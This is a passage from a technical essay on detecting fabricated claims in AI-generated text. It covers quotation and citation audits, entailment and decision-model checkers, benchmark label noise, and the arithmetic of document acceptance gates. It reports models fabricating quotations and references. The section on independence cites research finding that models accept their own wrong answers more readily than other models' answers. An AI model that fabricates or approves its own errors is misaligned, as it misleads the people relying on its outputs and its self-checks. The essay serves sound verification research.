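The gates can also miss fabrications because they check the form, not the sentence. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the allowed list, but it passed all the gates because the model had left the form's lists empty. All three raters said it should have failed. The fabrication rate can therefore be higher than the rejection rate, which is why Gupta calls the figures "verifier rejection rates".

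Checking a typical explanation with 14 claims took about nine millionths of a second, so there is little reason to leave these checks out where they apply. Fixing the number format and checking the prose for undeclared names and figures would remove some of the errors.

### Quotations

To check a quotation, a program searches the source for the same words in the same order. A character-by-character search produces false alarms over curly quotation marks, line breaks and capital letters, so most checkers normalise these first.

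Quotations that leave out words are harder to check. *GRACE* (2026) describes a set of questions and answers about Canadian law, written with the help of a model. When quoting a provision, the model often joined its opening words to the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers also quote statutes this way, but a simple search for the whole quotation would flag it as invented. *GRACE* therefore accepts a quotation if every fragment appears word for word in the act.

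That rule lets through some misleading quotations. Suppose the memo in the sales example had continued: "The manager said the fall was temporary and denied that the move had caused it." A generator could quote this as "The manager said … that the move had caused it." Both fragments appear in the memo in the right order, but the quotation reverses the manager's meaning. A checker could accept only unbroken quotations automatically and send every quotation with an omission to a person or a model to judge whether the source supports it.

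Even an unbroken quotation shows only that the words exist in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the search, and 98.0 percent of its claims had at least one. But a second model, whose verdicts largely agreed with those of two human annotators, judged that the quotations backed every detail of the claim in only 37.1 percent of cases.

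In one example, Claude wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation contained the recommendation for aspirin but not when to start it. In most of these gaps, Claude had found the evidence but quoted too little of it, rather than fabricating the claim. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 percent. A reader with only the quotation could not tell these claims from fabricated ones.

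Other models failed earlier, at the search step. Only 69.0 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the search, so even the simplest check would catch many of its faulty quotations.

### References

References can be checked against a catalogue of published works. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, used a program to audit the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. The program first looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and compared the registered title with the cited one. It did the same with preprint numbers. If neither confirmed the reference, it searched two open catalogues for the title. A title similarity of 85 percent or more counted as a match, and 50 to 85 percent as a partial match. If a catalogue didn't respond, the program could record the reference as "not checked" instead of "not found", so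 that the missing response did not count as evidence of fabrication.

This was İlter's second audit. The first reported that 17.0 percent of citations did not lead to a source, but the errors were mostly in the checker. It extracted references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, and it treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it flagged corresponded to a fabricated reference, and it extracted no references from 16 of the papers. The second audit used the papers' original source files and, after a review by hand, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so a different set of 50 papers could easily give a different rate.

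Nine of the 13 mixed parts of real publications with invented details. Two of these had the correct preprint number of the paper they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, but invented its authors and added "with GPT-4" to its title. A checker that only tests whether the identifier exists would accept this reference. Comparing authors isn't enough either, because an altered title can stop the search from finding the real paper. The automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries with help from an AI assistant.

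A checker can estimate how many references in a whole literature are fabricated, though not which ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references. A first search matched 95.1 percent of them. Removing non-academic items and correcting badly extracted titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent, and a search of Google Scholar matched some of the remainder. The researchers then subtracted the unmatched rate for the years before language models were in wide use, since those failures must have had other causes. They estimated that the four collections they studied would contain 146,932 hallucinated citations from 2025. The subtraction protects against the kind of mistake in İlter's first audit, as long as ordinary errors stayed about as common as before.

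A sentence can cite a real paper and still misreport it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a ledger that pairs every quantitative claim in a set of published criteria with a word-for-word quotation from its source, and blocks publication until every claim matches. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed, one because it contradicted its source and four because they were broader than the evidence. The author had read the cited papers and was under no deadline pressure. A reference lookup would not have caught these errors, because the cited papers were real.

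### Inserting the value instead of checking it

A system can also prevent some errors by inserting values itself instead of letting the model write them. The Taiwanese hospitals did this by displaying vital signs directly. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, which does it inside a sentence. The model writes a pointer such as `west.this_year`, and a program replaces it with 50. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of the three figures for this year, which the program would replace with 250. Because the formula is explicit, no checker has to guess it.

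In a test on 20 summaries of basketball games, the pointers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led to the right field 99.77 and 99.52 percent of the time. The researchers also tried searching the finished text for each value and linking it to the field it came from, but this was right only 35.4 and 46.1 percent of the time. Small numbers recur often in basketball statistics, so a 7 in the text could match many players' rebounds or assists. A filter that only checks whether a number occurs somewhere in the source has the same weakness.

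SymGen guarantees that the inserted value is copied exactly, but the model can still choose the wrong field, and MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* warns that a reader may not notice. SymGen also doesn't check the words around the pointer, so "Sales fell to 250" would have a valid pointer even if sales had risen to 250. In a study with 60 people, those who could see where each value came from decided about 20 percent faster whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at finding errors.

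Pointers give the model less freedom in wording. An inserted figure appears exactly as it is in the data or as the program calculates it. To say that the West lost "about a sixth" of its sales, the model has to write those words outside the pointer, where nothing verifies them. The effect on quality varied. When the prompt included examples, short biographies written with pointers were about as close to the test set's reference biographies as ordinary output was. For basketball summaries without an example, GPT-4's score for word overlap with the reference summaries, a rough measure of quality, fell from 4.94 to 2.24. Letting the model write normally and then convert its text to pointers raised the score to 4.66 but took about twice as many tokens. In the worst setting, 4 percent of the summaries contained a pointer that the program couldn't fill, so it printed "undefined" instead. SymGen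 also needs source data with named fields, so it doesn't work on an ordinary memo.

For prose sources, software can insert quotations in a similar way. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits a text into sentences and has Claude output pointers to them. The software then copies the cited sentences from the source, so the model can't misquote them. An earlier version of the documentation guaranteed that the pointers were valid. The current version warns that when developers ask for a list of values, some may lack citations. By default, the shortest quotation is a full sentence, though developers can divide the source into smaller pieces.

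Having software copy quotations prevents altered wording, but it doesn't ensure that a quotation is sufficient. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5's quotations were already word for word, so inserting them automatically would not by itself have raised the 37.1 percent figure.

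## Judging whether the source supports a claim

Fixed rules can't determine whether a quotation supports a claim, because that depends on meaning. A person or a model has to read the passage and the claim and judge.

### Entailment and the three verdicts

A passage can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. It supports, or entails, a claim if a reader who accepts the passage would also accept the claim. In the sales example, the memo reports that the West office moved in March. This entails "The West office changed address in March" and contradicts "The West office stayed where it was all year". The memo doesn't address "The West office moved to a larger building", which is consistent with the memo but not supported by it.

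Many checkers use one label, "unsupported", both for claims the source contradicts and for claims it doesn't address. This is fine for deciding whether to let a claim through, because neither kind should pass, but it misleads anyone who reads the flags as a count of falsehoods. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared claims from them with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 percent of claims were supported, 30.5 percent were not addressed and 1.2 percent were contradicted. With only two verdicts, nearly a third of the claims would have counted as unsupported, and a reader could easily have taken them for errors. Some of the 30.5 percent are surely false, but this comparison can't determine how many.

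A checker can point to a passage that contradicts a claim, but no single passage can show that the source lacks the information. Under the annotation rules in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information" when annotators disagree, because one annotator may have found a passage that another missed.

"Contradicted" is not necessarily the more reliable verdict, though. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of their judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The reviewer found 37 claims supported, 24 contradicted and 38 not addressed, and so disagreed with at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts.

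Some researchers want checkers to name the type of error as well. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted six types of error in short texts and asked models to identify them. GPT-5 averaged 49 percent correct across the six types and the error-free texts. The hardest type was a reversed link between two events, such as a swapped cause and effect, which no general-purpose model labelled correctly more than 27 percent of the time. The "after" in the sales commentary is a similar error. These figures understate how many errors the models detected, because a model can notice an error and still misname it. Bai and colleagues' own model did far better, but they had trained it on errors made the same way.

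### How checkers reach a verdict

**Small entailment models** are language models trained on pairs of passages and claims to score how well the passage supports the claim. Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024) used ready-made ones in *Provenance* to check answers written from retrieved documents, because they are fast and inexpensive to run. According to Hobbs and Hinson, MiniCheck, also from 2024, showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at this task. A later version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 generated by a much larger model (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying the Verifiers*).

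Small models perform poorly on claims that combine several facts or depend on a table. In Seo and colleagues' tests on a dataset of such claims, the small model MiniCheck scored about 60 out of 100, while OpenAI's o1 scored above 75.

Checkers can also rely too much on shared words. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested three MiniCheck models and two GPT models. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also tended to flag supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. "The North office moved in March" differs from the memo by one word, so a checker could miss this kind of error.

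**Prompted language models.** A general-purpose model can make the same judgement if the prompt contains the passage, the claim and a request for a verdict. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 models they tested. GPT-4o's score, for instance, rose from 83.3 to 87.3. They suspect that the task has too many edge cases for an instruction alone to cover.

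Getting a score from such a model is harder than getting a verdict. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, took the score from the probabilities that the model gave to its possible next tokens. But some providers don't release these probabilities. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) report in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* that OpenAI's interface doesn't return them for GPT-6 Astra. The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer isn't very informative. In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), described in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90 percent for 88 percent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its errors.

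Bouke also tested a method that asks for no verdict. A model scores how probable each sentence is with the source in the prompt and again without it:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log P(token | source) − log P(token | no source)]

One way to check a sentence is to compare the probability a language model gives it with and without the source. Removing the source usually makes a supported sentence much less probable but has little effect on an invented one. On answers written from retrieved passages, this method beat older entailment models. It was less accurate than an LLM prompted to judge whether the source supports the text, but used about 1/47 of the computing power. The method works worst on short factual answers, because the scoring model may give the answer a high probability even without the source.

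In 2026 several companies released decision models, including TypeSafe's Jev, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef. The user supplies a question and a fixed set of answers, and the model returns only a probability for each answer. The main attraction of these models is their low price. Checking a thousand claims cost do Rosario and Atef about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra.

A panel of several checkers can judge the same claim. Liu and colleagues tested different ways of combining three decision models to judge whether responses agreed with their sources. A majority vote did worse than the best model alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. A cascade, in which the best model passes a case on only when it is unsure, raised balanced accuracy (defined below) from 82.7 to 84.6 percent. They chose the cascade's settings on the test data, but choosing them on separate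 data lowered the score by at most about half a point.

GauntletScore, the checker that Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, uses a more elaborate rule. It splits a claim into parts and gives each part to two decision models as a closed question. Unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, it also queries a general-purpose model. A fixed formula starts from even odds and adjusts them with each answer, counting evidence against the claim only if two models agree on it. The first two models were right 98.7 percent of the time when they were confident enough to settle a claim alone, but they settled only a fifth of the claims this way.

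Using a panel of models doesn't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that a group of models including o3-mini-high did no better than o3-mini-high alone. One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample of 495 claims, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. The overlap can be worse in other tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), four judges graded essays by English learners, and in about 60 percent of cases all four were wrong, so no method of choosing among their grades could have given the right one.

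### Moving the threshold

A score becomes a verdict through a threshold: the checker flags every claim whose score falls below it. Suppose a checker gives the five supported claims in the sales commentary scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.70. It gives 0.74 to the claim that the West's fall came after the move, 0.35 to the new product and 0.04 to the customers' praise. (The scores are made up.)

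| Threshold | Fabrications flagged | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Raising the threshold can only add flags, so neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate can fall. No threshold here catches all three fabrications without a false alarm, because one fabrication scores higher than one supported claim. Only a better checker could put those two in the right order. The AUC, a common measure of this ordering, is the probability that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. In this example, 14 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.93. Jev's AUC was 0.87 on Do Rosario and Atef's sample.

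Annotators had marked 29 percent of the claims that Jev scored around 0.05 as supported, so its low scores can't be read as the probability that a claim is supported. The right threshold also varies with the material. Godbole and Jia found that the same checker could overestimate the share of unsupported claims in one dataset and underestimate it in another. They recommend checking its verdicts against human labels on any new kind of document, and found that tuning the threshold on labelled examples consistently reduced the error in the estimated share.

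The examples used to choose a confidence cut-off shouldn't also be used to test it. Do Rosario and Atef built a cascade that passed Jev's less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8 percent when they chose the cut-off on the same claims they scored it on, and 74.1 percent when they chose cut-offs on other claims.

A checker can also use two thresholds and leave claims that score between them undecided. The next table shows Do Rosario and Atef's results when they counted only Jev's more confident verdicts.

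| Share of claims Jev decided | Unsupported claims let through, among those decided |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23.2% |
| 69.1% | 16.8% |
| 55.8% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 2.1% |

The excellent result in the last row covers only 35 percent of claims. The rest are harder and need another judge, which in the cascade was GPT-6 Astra. The cascade matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of the cost, but sending Astra the same number of claims chosen at random worked about as well. Jev's confidence helps separate its correct verdicts from its errors, as the table shows, but in this sample the saving came from sending Astra fewer claims, not from using that confidence to choose them.

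### The state of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark

The main public benchmark for this task is LLM-AggreFact. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a source text and a human label of supported or unsupported. The datasets include news summaries, meeting summaries, answers to experts' questions and sentences from Wikipedia.

About 78 percent of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 78 percent of the time. The leaderboard therefore uses balanced accuracy:

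balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

The first share is one minus the false alarm rate, and the second is the catch rate. Accepting every claim scores 50 percent, as does guessing at random. The leaderboard averages the scores for the 11 datasets without weighting them by size, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

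In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a score of 79.51 percent for GauntletScore, against 79.45 for the best published system, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. The two are tied, since GauntletScore's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.47 to 80.53. The next four systems, all decision models, scored between 78.5 and 79.0. Hobbs and Hinson froze their system before the test and published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score.

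They also scored the panel's two decision models separately, without naming them.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Decision model A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Decision model B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

Each decision model missed a third of the unsupported claims, and the panel missed more than a fifth. The panel caught 10.6 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than model A, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at about 18 percent compared with about 11, so its balanced accuracy was less than two points better. Error rates like these are a serious problem in long documents, where a checker has hundreds of chances to err.

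GauntletScore also includes an exact check, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

### Equal scores, different errors

Balanced accuracy averages two kinds of error, so very different checkers can get the same score. Three of the judges that Liu and colleagues tested on whether responses agreed with their sources were almost exactly level:

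| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% |

Out of 100 responses with unsupported content, Decider would miss about 31 and GPT-6 Sol about 6. Out of 100 faithful responses, Decider would flag about 3 and GPT-6 Sol about 29. A hospital with nurses to review the flags would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol, while someone who deletes flagged sentences automatically might prefer Decider.

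Part of the difference may only be in strictness, which a new threshold could change. Data from do Rosario and Atef suggest this for Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The two were within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, but Jev let through 23.2 percent of unsupported claims and Astra 14.1 percent. Of the 26 unsupported claims that only one of them let through, Jev let through 22. The split would have been more even if they had been equally strict and wrong about different claims.

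Other pairs of checkers differ in more than strictness. Godbole and Jia compared the claims flagged by GPT-4 Turbo and by the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, whose average scores were about a point apart. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. On the answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo kept 68 percent of supported claims and caught 53 percent of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. A developer studying a generator's errors could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which checker they used.

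### How much of the error belongs to the benchmark

A checker that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. The researchers selected 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and three other model judges approved its reasoning, and two people reviewed each one.

| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
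|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of these well-argued disagreements. One ambiguous example depended on whether "Red Devils" meant Manchester United, which a football fan would know but the document didn't explain. Others involved vague wording, missing context or rounding, much like the hard cases in the definition of fabrication.

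Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised o1's score from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's score rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and it fell from second place to fifth among nine models. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the clean-up targeted examples where models' answers differed from the labels. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models they had used to find these examples, but similar models probably give many of the same answers.

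Based on these figures, a perfect checker would score roughly 89 percent. It would lose 6.7 points to wrong labels and, if it matched the label on half of the ambiguous examples, about 4.5 more. About half of the gap between today's 79.5 percent and a perfect score would then be due to flaws in the benchmark. The estimate could easily be off by several points, since Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16 percent to the full datasets. They had first removed about 42 percent of the examples as too unclear to verify, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't explain what "this" is.

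Wrong labels are concentrated in certain datasets. In one set of news summaries, the number of examples labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Hobbs and Hinson's decision model A caught only 37 percent of the claims labeled unsupported in that set, so some of its misses may have been correct verdicts. Wrong labels could also explain part of the overlap between Jev's errors and GPT-6 Astra's, because two checkers that judge a mislabeled claim correctly will both be marked wrong.

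Human annotators also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset in which the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131 after people reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model. Under the earlier labels, a checker that found one of the extra 504 errors would have had it scored as a false alarm. *DeepFact* (2026) calls such label noise a growing bottleneck as models improve. Better procedures may reduce it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two new annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94 percent of them. However, they were given the relevant passage, so they did not have to find it, which is the hardest part of the job.

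### Does the checker need to be independent of the generator?

If a model misreads a passage when generating a claim, it may misread the passage again when checking that claim. The best evidence for this comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six models answered questions about medical images and then each judged wrong answers from all six. Each judgement took place in a new session without the earlier conversation, and the prompt didn't reveal which model had written the answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

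A likely explanation is that the judges made the same mistake twice. When the models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated the error, or made a compatible one, 79 percent of the time. The judges can't have been favouring a name they recognized.

Having a model review its work in a fresh context may achieve little by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a fresh context helps because the instructions and reasoning in the original session bias a model towards approving its own work. But in a reanalysis of that paper's experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant difference between fresh-context review, which scored 28.6 percent, and same-session review, which scored 27.1 percent. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct.

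The case for a separate checker also has limits. Jin and colleagues used small open-weight models on images, and the effect may be weaker when a strong model compares a sentence with a text. A separate checker may also be too weak to catch the generator's errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 generators with 15 checkers, found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect because their wrong answers were more consistent and better structured. So a strong model checking its own output in a fresh context might catch more errors than a weaker model from another company.

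Whether the strong model or the independent checker is better depends on how much more readily the strong model accepts its own fabrications than other models'. Suppose the strong model catches 85 percent of other models' fabrications, and the independent checker catches 66 percent, about the same as Hobbs and Hinson's decision models. If the odds that the strong model accepts a fabrication are 2.3 times as high when the fabrication is its own, its catch rate falls to 71 percent, still above the independent checker's. If the odds are 8.5 times as high, its catch rate falls to 40 percent, well below the independent checker's.

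Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Models are trained on much of the same text, and some checkers, including MiniCheck, are trained on examples that a general-purpose model wrote. The safest choice is a strong checker from a different family, meaning it isn't a larger, smaller or newer version of the generator. If no available checker is both strong and from a different family, the way to choose is to measure the share of the generator's own fabrications that each candidate catches. Testing on other models' errors would make the generator look better at checking its own work than it is.

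## The zero-tolerance rule for accepting a document

A checker judges each claim separately, so deciding whether to accept the whole document takes another rule. A zero-tolerance rule accepts a document only if the checker flags none of its claims. The usual alternative is an average-score threshold, which accepts a document if enough of its claims pass, say 97 percent. At that threshold, a report with 300 claims can be accepted with nine unsupported ones, and a reader could act on any of them. The number allowed also grows with length, from one in a 40-claim letter to nine in the report, although readers of long reports have no reason to accept more fabricated claims.

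An average score is useful for comparing generators, but it is a poor basis for accepting a single document because people rely on particular sentences. A zero-tolerance rule rejects a document if the checker flags anything in it. A document can still pass because the checker missed a fabrication, or fail because of a false alarm.

### A tolerant gate and a strict benchmark

CuratorKIT, a data-preparation toolkit by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), accepts or rejects answers by score alone, so an answer that scores 0.7 can pass even if the judge model has listed unsupported claims in it.

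This is defensible for training data, since nobody relies on any single example. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, raised the pass mark to 0.8 and trained a model on filtered and unfiltered data. For data written by the two larger of their three generators, the best filter raised the trained model's word overlap with reference answers by only 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. A few bad examples did little harm there, but a few bad sentences in a discharge letter could do much more.

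The FACTS Grounding benchmark counts a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported claim of this kind fails the whole response (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). In the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge each response separately (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). A model's score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, after a deduction for responses that don't properly answer the request.

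That deduction exists because a strict rule rewards answers that say very little. For example, a model asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could reply that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too", which is useless even though the document supports all of it.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score at 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9, GPT-5 at 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1 and o3 scored 36.2. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. All of these models are older than today's best.

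It would be easy to conclude that the best models fabricate in a quarter of their responses, but the judges make mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated, and the published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it failed | Grounded responses it wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
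| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

If the judges erred at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never fabricated would score about 78 percent, and a model that fabricated in every response would score about 42 percent. So a score of 74 or 76 percent could be close to the maximum. The estimate is rough, because o3 and o4-mini scored below 42 percent. Either the judges were harsher on those two models than on the test responses, or many of the two models' responses didn't answer the request.

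### The arithmetic

Suppose a document has n claims, each with a probability u of being unsupported. The checker has a catch rate s and a false alarm rate f. It can flag a claim in two ways. The claim is unsupported and the checker catches it, with probability us, or the claim is supported and the checker flags it by mistake, with probability (1 − u)f. The document passes if neither happens to any of its n claims:

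P(document passes) = (1 − us − (1 − u)f)ⁿ

Suppose 2 percent of the claims in a 40-claim document are unsupported on average, and the checker has a catch rate of 67 percent and a false alarm rate of 11 percent. These checker rates are roughly those of the better of the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson scored separately. Each claim then has about a 12 percent chance of being flagged, so the chance that the document passes with no flags is 0.8788⁴⁰, or 0.57 percent.

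Two related formulas are more informative. A document with no fabrications passes only if the checker raises no false alarm on any claim:

P(faithful document passes) = (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 0.9%

And among the documents that pass, some still contain a fabrication:

P(accepted document has an unsupported claim) = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − f) / (1 − us − (1 − u)f)]ⁿ ≈ 26%

Without any check, that last figure would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent.

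Of 10,000 such documents, about 4,460 are faithful and 5,540 contain at least one unsupported claim. The gate accepts 57 of them, of which 42 are faithful and 15 are not. The rule therefore roughly halves the share of contaminated documents, from 55 percent of the original set to 26 percent of those accepted. I would not call this a working gate, because it rejects more than 99 percent of the faithful documents and leaves 9,943 documents to be rewritten.

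A checker with a better benchmark score does not fix this. GauntletScore catches 77 percent of fabricated claims and wrongly flags about 18 percent of faithful ones. At those rates, only about 0.03 percent of faithful 40-claim documents would pass, and 20 percent of accepted documents would still contain a fabrication.

With catch rate s and false alarm rate f, a document with one unsupported claim is (1 − s)/(1 − f) times as likely to pass as a faithful one of the same length. Here that ratio is 0.33/0.89, or 37 percent. It depends mostly on the catch rate. False alarms affect faithful and contaminated documents almost equally, so a checker that raises more of them rejects more documents without making the accepted ones more reliable. To accept 90 percent of faithful 40-claim documents, a checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26 percent. For 300-claim documents, the rate would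 have to be about 0.035 percent. For fewer than 1 percent of accepted documents to contain a fabrication, the checker would need a catch rate of about 99 percent.

Relaxing the rule doesn't make up for a noisy checker either. If the gate allowed up to five flags per document, it would accept 73 percent of faithful documents, but about 50 percent of the accepted documents would contain an unsupported claim, only slightly better than the 55 percent with no check.

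### When errors are not independent

The formulas assume that every claim has the same chance of being unsupported and that the checker's errors on different claims are independent. Neither is likely to be true.

False alarms probably cluster, because a checker that wrongly flags heavy paraphrase will repeatedly flag one writer's documents and not another's. Suppose all the false alarms fell in half of the documents, at a rate of 22 percent in those documents. The average would still be 11 percent, but half of the faithful documents would pass instead of 1 percent. Any such variation between documents raises the pass rate, so the 0.9 percent figure is pessimistic.

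Fabrications also cluster. In İlter's audit of reference lists, two papers contained nearly all of them. Suppose the 2 percent came entirely from documents with five unsupported claims each. Only 16 percent of documents would then contain any, and a checker would have five independent chances to catch each of those documents, so about 0.1 percent of accepted documents would contain a fabrication.

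But five fabrications in one document may well be of the same type, and a checker that misses one may miss them all. If it always caught either all five or none, about 10 percent of accepted documents would be contaminated, some 75 times as many as if it caught or missed each one independently at the same average error rates. Only a test on whole documents can show which case is closer to the truth.

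### Designing the gate

The next table compares several designs for the same 40-claim documents. The rows with two checkers assume the checkers' errors are independent. The last row assumes a stronger reader rechecks every flagged claim, clears 90 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly clears 10 percent of the correct flags.

| Design | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faithful documents accepted | Accepted documents with an unsupported claim |
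|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 67% | 11% | 0.9% | 26% |
| Two checkers, either can flag | 89% | 21% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Two checkers, both must flag | 45% | 1.2% | 61% | 36% |
| One checker, then a stronger reader for flagged claims | 60% | 1.1% | 64% | 28% |

The last design is the most attractive because it accepts about 70 times as many faithful documents as one checker alone, and the accepted documents are only slightly worse. The stronger reader, which may be a model or a person, has to read only about five claims per document. A better generator also helps. If an instruction lowered the unsupported share from 2 to 0.5 percent, the 28 percent in the last row would fall to about 8 percent.

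Rereading flagged claims lowers false alarms, while rereading accepted claims lowers misses. Jacovi and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck its verdict on each sentence against the excerpt it had picked as evidence. This cut the share of ungrounded responses it missed from 32 to 18 percent, but raised the share of grounded responses it wrongly failed from 17 to 39 percent. Hobbs and Hinson counted evidence against a claim only when two models agreed. On a sample of 2,992 claims, their system's false alarm rate was 2.7 points lower than that of its strictest model alone, and its catch rate was 2.0 points lower.

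Exact checks should come first because they take almost no compute. They catch more fabrications but also add false alarms, so a person or a stronger model should review their flags too, unless the mismatch is indisputable.

CuratorKIT runs some of the gates that need the least computation first. In one test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran 184 samples, including a batch of clean controls, through a gate that looks for passwords and access keys, and it rejected all of them. They take this as confirmation that the sequence works, but the high rejection count is misleading because it includes the clean controls.

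If the checker is unsure about a claim, the gate should treat the claim as flagged. This reduces misses but raises false alarms, often steeply. In do Rosario and Atef's experiment, Jev reached its lowest miss rate only by leaving about two thirds of the claims undecided. A gate that rejected every document with an undecided claim would reject almost every document, so uncertain claims should go to the stronger reader first and count against the document only if that reader is also unsure.

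An unchecked claim should not pass either. Hobbs and Hinson counted as unsupported seven claims that their system refused to process. That is the safe choice when deciding whether to accept a document, but the record should keep failed checks separate from fabrications. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models and looked up the citations in two databases. When they counted every unverified citation as a hallucination, 89.8 percent of the 500 responses contained one. When they left out citations whose lookup had never finished, the figure was 74.2 percent. The difference of 78 responses reflects failed database requests rather than known model errors.

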